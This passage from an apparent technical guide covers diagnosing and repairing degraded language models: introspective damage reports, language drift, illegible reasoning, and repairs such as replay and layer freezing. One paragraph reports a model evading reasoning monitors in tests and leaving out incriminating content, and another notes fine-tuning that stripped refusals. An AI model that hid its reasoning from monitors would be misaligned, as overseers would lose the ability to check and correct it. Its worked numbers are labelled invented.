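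At these rates, a positive report would be much more informative than a negative one. Suppose 10% of the models a developer checks are damaged, and each damaged model reports it 20% of the time. If a model denies being damaged, the probability that it is damaged falls only to about 8%. A positive report would be nearly conclusive if healthy models never reported damage. But even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate more than half of the positive reports would come from healthy models.

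Even when a model detects an injection correctly, the rest of its report may be invented. Lindsey warns that the experiment supports only the detection and the name of the concept, not descriptions such as "overly intense". When Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by claiming that it had detected a thought, the model's most probable next word was "elephant", although they had injected nothing.

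Later work supports the basic result but leaves its explanation open. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role it learned in post-training (the training after pretraining), so this ability seems to depend mostly on that stage. Developers can also train it directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights correctly reported an injected thought about a volcano, a concept that was not in its training for this task.

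*Introspection or entropy?* re-examines the effect in open models. Its title suggests a simpler explanation, that an injection might just make a model's predictions less certain and so make an unlikely "yes" more likely. A good control would be to inject the same vector and ask an unrelated question whose answer is "no". If the model answers "yes" to that too, its report of an injected thought isn't evidence of detection. Uncertainty alone can't explain why a model names the right concept, but the injected vector could directly raise the probability of the word for that concept.

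Actual damage is probably harder for a model to report than an injected concept, because the concept has a name and the errors added by a corrupted matrix correspond to no word. In Gurnee and colleagues' version of the experiment, injecting only the verbalisable part of a concept produced reports nearly as often as injecting the lens directions. Injecting the remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength. Most errors from damaged weights would presumably resemble the remainder, and the model also has to write its report with those same weights.

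Faults in token selection may be an exception. Lindsey placed an unsuitable word, "bread", in a model's answer and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. A server that picks a wrong token also produces a word that doesn't fit the model's earlier hidden states, so a model might say it didn't intend a stray Thai word in its reply. But it might also call the word a mistake only because the word looks out of place in the text. Such a remark is a reason to check the server logs, but it isn't enough to diagnose the fault.

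### When training rewards only the result

Training meant to improve a model's language can also make it harder to read. Lee and colleagues call this language drift and measured it with two small translation networks, one translating French into English and the other translating that English into German. They trained each network separately, then trained the two together. In the joint training, the first network's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so nothing rewarded the first for writing good English.

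They scored both steps against reference translations with BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over three runs for the versions with joint training. The last two rows use an English model trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| None after the separate training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, rewarded for the German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
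| Both, also rewarded for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, also rewarded for probable English that fits a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When only the German counted in training, the English score fell by more than half while the German score improved. A reader of the English messages would have concluded that the first network had forgotten how to translate, but the second network could use them better than before. Bad English therefore did not prove that the content was gone. However, most of the gain came from training the second network, which raised the German score to 22.4 without changing the English.

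The reward for probable English stopped much of the drift, but a probable sentence can still describe the wrong thing. Adding a reward for matching a picture brought the messages closer to the reference translations. The two versions trained with these rewards also produced the best German, so the private code wasn't the most efficient way for the networks to communicate. They drifted into it because the original reward didn't prevent it.

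The first network also had no reason to stop writing, so it tended to repeat one token over and over, and the researchers had to limit its messages to the length of the French sentence. A repetition loop can therefore come from a missing incentive as well as from damaged weights.

Similar drift appeared in much larger models once developers began to train them to reason by writing out their working before answering. DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and a fixed layout, but did not require the reasoning to be in any particular language (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

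For the next model, R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If 190 of 200 words are in the right language, the reward is 0.95. The company tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. Without it, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, and the model's results were about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in programming.

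### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

Li, Xin and colleagues argue that mixing Chinese and English is useful. They looked for switches between the two languages in answers to 500 mathematics problems and compared models from the same family at different stages of training. On Chinese prompts, Qwen2.5-32B switched languages in 14.8% of its answers after pretraining and in 8.8% after instruction tuning. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with rewards for correct results, switched in 77.4% of its answers, with about seven switches per problem.

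Preventing QwQ from writing any English words in its answers to the Chinese prompts lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Some switches to English have an obvious advantage. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token, while each of the two Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and is more ambiguous.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that mixing languages helps in general. QwQ switched languages in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts, so when it switched, it was mostly to English. Blocking switches may also have harmed the model simply by forcing it to write in a way it hadn't practised. On fill-in questions from China's university entrance examination, the same block improved the results. Switches can help or harm, since accuracy rose by 2.92 points when the researchers used a probe to decide which ones to allow.

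A preference for the languages a model learned best would explain much of this. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script significantly improved their answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A user who reads only Arabic then gets a better answer but can't follow the reasoning.

The training method can also spread habits that don't help. DeepSeek-AI had R1-Zero write 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's reward *r* with the others':

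advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 or 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in a right answer more probable, including tokens that contributed nothing. If an odd word happens to appear in three right answers and three wrong ones, its total advantage is 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about 3.5, so the model will use it more often. Such coincidences should cancel out over many questions, but a reward for correct answers won't remove a harmless habit that has already formed.

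### Illegible reasoning text

Some reasoning models have written text that isn't in any human language. A comment on the post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. The commenter compares it to language drift and doubts that it is an efficient shorthand, since it repeats a word for no apparent reason.

Anyone interpreting garbled text from a model should first rule out a fault in the software that runs it. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1, hosted by the provider Novita, answered 100 difficult science questions three times each. GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was. The average score was 2.28 and no answer scored above 5, while the post treats 7 or more as highly illegible. The author concludes that another provider, whose copy of R1 had often written gibberish, had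 probably set up the model badly. No official DeepSeek version of R1 was still available for comparison, but the result shows that R1's weights can produce legible reasoning.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that several smaller models trained on R1's output reached high accuracy while writing nonsensical tokens after further training on mathematics, especially when that training used a high sampling temperature. A high temperature produces more improbable tokens, and a model that still earns its reward despite them might learn to work around them.

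How legible a text is depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* proposes judging a model's reasoning by whether weaker models can use it, which matters when a small model has to monitor a large one. This test could miss a private code if the weaker model had learned the code from the stronger one's output, so people should also read a sample of the reasoning.

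Legible reasoning can also leave out what matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded. The company found no evidence of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. The overview therefore describes a loss of information for the reader but gives no sign that the model's English has deteriorated.

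Some of a model's reasoning might also never become text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts are alarmed by Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which run the hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. They worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. A developer who looked only for strange words would not notice this.

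### Lost ability or a change of code?

A model that writes illegible reasoning may have lost some of its ability to write ordinary language, or it may still have this ability but use a code that serves it better. The evidence for a useful code is strongest for mixed languages, since preventing the model from switching languages lowered accuracy in one test. The evidence is much weaker for nonsensical text. Lee and colleagues' translation networks did better when they stayed close to English, and R1 could answer questions with legible reasoning when it ran properly.

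Researchers in a Quanta Magazine article doubt that reasoning text has to mean anything, or that training rewards models for accurately describing how they reach their answers. But in the discussion of the R1 test, one researcher points out that illegible reasoning could help a model find the answer, even if legible reasoning would help it more.

A developer can test whether an illegible passage carries information the model uses by changing the passage and letting the model finish its answer from there. The developer can then compare how many questions the model gets right with the original and changed passages.

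| Replacement for the passage | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | The passage contributed nothing. |
| Random tokens of the same length | 80%, but 60% with nothing | The model benefited from the extra computation, not from the words. |
| A plain English version | 80%, but 60% with nothing or random tokens | The passage had a meaning that English can express as well. |
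| A plain English version | 60%, as with nothing or random tokens | The passage may have been a useful code, or the English version may have missed its meaning. |

These accuracies are invented, and real results will rarely be so clear. In the last case, a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the earlier reasoning about the question could help. If this copy answers better with the original passage than with the English translation, the passage probably contains information that the translation lost.

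The developer should also give the model ordinary writing tasks. If it writes good English letters and summaries but its reasoning is odd, it has kept its language ability and stopped using it in one setting. If the letters contain the same nonsense as the reasoning, the ability is probably damaged or inaccessible. The developer should also test the version from before the training, because the model may never have learned to write well. R1-Zero, for example, was limited at general writing, but it had never had the instruction tuning that usually teaches it.

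## Repairing the model and confirming the repair

The choice of repair depends on the diagnosis, because a repair that works for one kind of damage can be useless for another. For example, retraining a model does not fix a fault in the runtime.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The software or hardware makes errors | Fix the runtime or go back to its last good version, and leave the weights alone | Engineers' time |
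| A corrupt file, an edit or compression damaged the weights | Restore a good copy, then repeat the edit or compression more carefully | Little, if a good copy exists |
| Further training made an ability inaccessible | Retrain briefly on the old ability, or restore the earlier checkpoint | Some or all of what the model has newly learned |
| Further training erased an ability | Restore the earlier checkpoint, or retrain at length if there isn't one | The new abilities, or a large amount of data and computing |

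Restoring a checkpoint is the most reliable of these remedies for damaged weights. It brings back every old ability, including those nobody has tested, and the developer doesn't need to know which components failed. But it discards everything the model has learned since then. A developer who needs the new abilities can restore the checkpoint and repeat the training with some protection for the old ones. Replay and freezing, the best-tested kinds of protection, work during training, so using them as a repair usually requires a second training run.

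### Replay

Replay mixes old or old-style text into the new training, which corrects damage to older abilities as it arises. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replay data

A larger λ gives more weight to the old abilities. The replay loss can be the usual one, which rewards the model for predicting the next token of the old text. Alternatively, it can be the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy made before training:

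KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the old model gave "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the new model's probabilities match the old model's. Ordinary next-token training on text from the old model has the same effect on average, but it is noisier because one time in ten the text would contain "is" and push the new model towards the wrong verb.

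Developers often don't have the original training data, so Marek and colleagues had the old model write the replay text. They gave the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as an essay on Cinderella or the start of a Python program. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Without replay, its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge fell. KL replay prevented almost all of the loss, whether the text came from the model itself or from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Next-token replay on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn to imitate a second kind of unfamiliar text.

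The replay text and the frozen copy used in a repair must come from a version of the model saved before the damage, because otherwise the training would preserve the fault. Random samples contain little text in rare languages. If Czech made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, 10,000 samples would include only about ten Czech texts, so the developer should generate more by starting some samples with Czech words.

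Replay takes fairly little extra computation, since in most of the experiments each batch of replay text was a quarter the size of the batch of new text. It also made it safe to train with a high learning rate, which shortens training. But replay can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. A model with 6 million weights that had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by losing English, while the same model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without that loss. Most of the models in the study had at most 46 million weights, and the Verilog test didn't measure grammar or writing, so the evidence for repairing language in large models is indirect.

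Generated replay works less well for individual facts. Zheng and colleagues tried an older version of it, LAMOL, on their invented biographies. After they removed generated samples that were malformed, repeated or didn't match a person in the dataset, fewer than 20% were left. The table compares the accuracy of several methods at the end of training on the new people.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
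|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Generated replay (LAMOL) | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

The two studies may differ because a model can reproduce the general character of its training text much more easily than 100,000 arbitrary birthdays. Real old data is better where it exists. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of both kinds for a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public.

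Replay also takes up space that new examples could fill. In one comparison in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), 59 generated examples replaced new ones. The largest drop on tasks outside the replay was 0.68 points, compared with 1.76 for random replay, but the new task also improved less, by 0.49 points instead of 0.98. *Replay on Demand* (2026) proposes adding old text only when the model's loss on it rises above the original model's. The paper warns that a higher loss isn't the same as a lost ability, and that the method can detect forgetting only in the kinds of text the replay data contains.

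### Freezing layers or columns

A developer who has no old data can freeze some of the model's weights during training. Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom layers and the input embeddings because changes to the hidden states began there and accumulated through the layers above. This raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Among the other methods that needed no stored data and kept accuracy on the new questions above 99%, the best reached 22.6%. Replaying real old data still worked far better than freezing.

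How many layers to freeze depends on how different the new task is. Training on ten examples of obedience made Llama 2 answer 99.8% of harmful requests. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing six reduced it to 1.2%. But when Llama 3 had to learn new facts in an unfamiliar format, freezing six layers lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing only the bottom layer instead, and only after the first of ten rounds, raised the rate to 70.9%. The bottom layers aren't always the best ones to preserve. Ahuja and Blevins restored the most reading comprehension by reverting the middle layers.

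A more selective method first measures which weights the old abilities use. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, developed it for teaching a new language to an instruction-tuned model. Source-Shielded Updates have three steps:

1. Run the model on 500 examples in its old language. Score each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of the input values it receives. A weight of 0.5 whose inputs have a combined length of 2 scores 1, while a weight of 0.8 whose inputs have a length of 0.1 scores 0.08.
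2. Add up the scores in each column of each matrix, and freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals.
3. Train the remaining columns on text in the new language.

A column holds all the weights that multiply one input, so freezing it stops training from changing how that input affects every output. After training on Igbo, the model with frozen columns followed 67.0% of the instructions in a standard test, almost the same as the original model's 67.5%. A model with the same share of weights frozen individually followed 45.7%.

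Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted OLMo 2 models to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using 200 million tokens per language. On tasks entirely in English, ordinary training lowered scores by an average of 20.3% in the model with 7 billion weights and 22.3% in the one with 13 billion. Shielding cut these losses to 3.4% and 2.8%. The next table shows more results for the smaller model, averaged over the five languages.

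| Training | Change in English chat and instruction tasks | Translation into the new language (chrF++) | Reading comprehension in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.1 | 33.4% |
| All weights | −34.1% | 30.7 | 39.3% |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | −9.0% | 19.9 | 31.8% |
| Half the columns frozen at random | −18.2% | 30.2 | 39.4% |
| Source-Shielded Updates | −5.9% | 31.0 | 40.3% |

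With AdaLoRA, the model kept its English fairly well but learned almost nothing. The comparison with random columns is more informative because it shows that choosing columns by their use in English matters, in addition to limiting the number of changes. Shielding also reduced the mixing of languages. A model trained on Igbo with a rival method, which froze matrices at random, produced sentences such as "To take care nke a wood table". With that method, 6.4% of replies to English prompts mixed languages, compared with 1.0% with shielding.

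The scoring doesn't need the model's own training data, since a public set of instructions worked about as well. But the researchers didn't compare shielding with replay, and they protected only English. A developer who wants to keep Czech as well would have to include Czech examples in the first step. Freezing more columns leaves less capacity for the new language, so the researchers recommend freezing at least 60% of them when the old abilities matter most and less than 40% when the new language matters most.

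The experiments also give a rough idea of how much text it takes to retrain a language that a model has really lost. The shielded model's reading comprehension rose from 30.1% to 35.7% with 20 million tokens of Igbo, and to 40.1% with ten times as much text.

### Repairs that keep the current model

Repeating the training may be too expensive, or the developer may have only the finished model. The simplest repair in that case is to average its weights with those of the earlier checkpoint:

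merged weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

If α is 0.2, every weight moves a fifth of the way back. The resulting model's behavior may not fall between that of the two models, because a network multiplies weights together. For example, if one model multiplies an input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies it by −2 and then by −3, both return six times the input, but a model with the average of their weights always returns zero.

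Harmon and colleagues tested such mixtures on three models with 7 billion weights. Even a small share of the old weights made Qwen2.5 Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker improved slightly overall but failed some items it had previously got right. The researchers conclude that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. They suspect that their checkpoints had drifted too far apart, and note that successful merges in other studies often combined eight or more models.

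Thede and colleagues found that merging reduced forgetting but also reduced what the models had learned about law. Their models had made only one pass over 60,000 examples, so they had probably drifted less. Merging takes little compute, so it is worth trying after light fine-tuning, as long as the developer tests the result as a new model.

Preference training such as DPO can restore some default behaviour. Thede and colleagues found that it brought back most of Llama's ability to follow instructions and raised the model's coverage of relevant information from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it. Scores for multi-turn conversations recovered only partly. These results are consistent with preference training changing which answers a model prefers, but they are weaker evidence that it could restore lost vocabulary or grammar.

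Some newer methods aim to repair a model without this trade-off. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) use singular value decomposition to filter the change in each weight matrix. The method needs only the two checkpoints and no data. Across 14 combinations of model and task, they report that it balanced old and new abilities better than the other methods they compared. The method resembles an experiment by Palit and colleagues, in which removing the largest direction of change restored old facts but made the model lose some new ones.

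Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the damaged weights alone and add a small side network that corrects the last hidden state *h* before the readout:

repaired state = h + g × correction

The gate *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. It should be close to 1 for general questions and close to 0 for the specialised task, where the fine-tuned model is already good. A second network generates the side network from the average shift in the model's hidden states on 150 general prompts. This second network first has to learn from other repaired models with the same base, and these experiments used nine.

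The side network adds about 0.13% to the size of a model. In tests on six fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the repaired versions reached 93.4% of the base models' general score and kept 99.5% of the specialised score. The 93.4% is a share of the base models' score, not of the points lost in fine-tuning. If a base model scored 60 and fine-tuning lowered this to 54, a repaired score of 56 would be 93% of the original but would recover only a third of the loss. Twelve of the 15 general tests had fixed answer options, so they are weak evidence of how well the models write.

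### Confirming the repair

Developers first test a repair on items they did not use in the retraining. They should compare the repaired version item by item with both the damaged version and the last good one, on the servers that will run the repaired version.

The developer also has to test abilities that nobody complained about, because retraining, like any further training, can cause new damage. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports the worst change as well as the average, and the average alone could hide such damage. The tests should also include other languages, especially those related to the repaired one and those in non-Latin scripts.

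Long conversations can reveal faults that single questions miss. If 1% of replies slip into the wrong language, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one slip. Test conversations should include instructions in the first turn that still apply in the last, such as a request to answer only in Czech.

The next round of training may undo a repair. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on six sets of facts in turn. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of its recall of the first set. When half of each update's material came from earlier sets, it retained 84.8%. It then learned somewhat less of the second set (38.1% instead of 45.8%) and about as much of the later sets as before. Its average recall of all six sets was still only 31.0%, compared with 61.2% for a model that learned them together.

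To test how lasting a repair is, the developer can give the same further training to copies of the repaired model and the last good version. Both may lose some language ability, but if the repaired model loses much more, the restored ability was less secure than it appeared from its score.

### From a complaint to a confirmed repair

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A company trains a multilingual model further on English contracts. Czech customers then complain that it makes grammatical errors and switches into English.

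The developer tests the versions from before and after this training on 1,000 four-option questions about Czech grammar and vocabulary. Accuracy has fallen from 82% to 54%. The new version gets 310 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong. When the developer runs the old version twice, only about 40 answers change from right to wrong, so variation between runs doesn't explain the drop. The new version also scores 54% on a reference implementation, and the checksums match, so the company's servers are not the cause.

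Next, the developer briefly retrains a copy of the damaged model on Czech sentences that contain none of the tested words. Its accuracy rises to 79%. A model that never learned Czech reaches only 27% after the same retraining, so the damaged model still stored most of its Czech.

Restoring the old checkpoint would solve the customers' problem, but accuracy on contracts would drop from 88% to 71%. The developer therefore compares the briefly retrained copy with a second candidate. To make it, the developer restores the old checkpoint and repeats the contract training with KL replay, using text that the old version wrote, some of it in Czech.

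| Test | Before contracts | Damaged | Brief retraining | Repeated training with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech questions | 82% | 54% | 79% | 81% |
| English contracts | 71% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Polish questions | 80% | 61% | 66% | 79% |
| 20-turn conversations entirely in Czech | 94% | 41% | 70% | 92% |
| Czech questions after another round of English training | 74% | – | 58% | 73% |

Brief retraining appears successful on the first two tests and costs much less. But the other three show that Polish is still damaged, that the model still drifts out of Czech in long conversations, and that the next round of training would undo most of the repair, so the company chooses the second candidate.

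This candidate misses 45 Czech questions that the good version got right, and gets 35 right that the good version missed. The net loss of 10 has a standard error of about 9, so it could easily be due to chance. Fluent Czech readers then compare 100 letters from each version without knowing which is which, and find no clear difference. The company installs the model on one group of servers, repeats the tests there and gets the same results before replacing the damaged version everywhere. It keeps the old checkpoint and adds the Czech and Polish tests to the checks it does after every training run.
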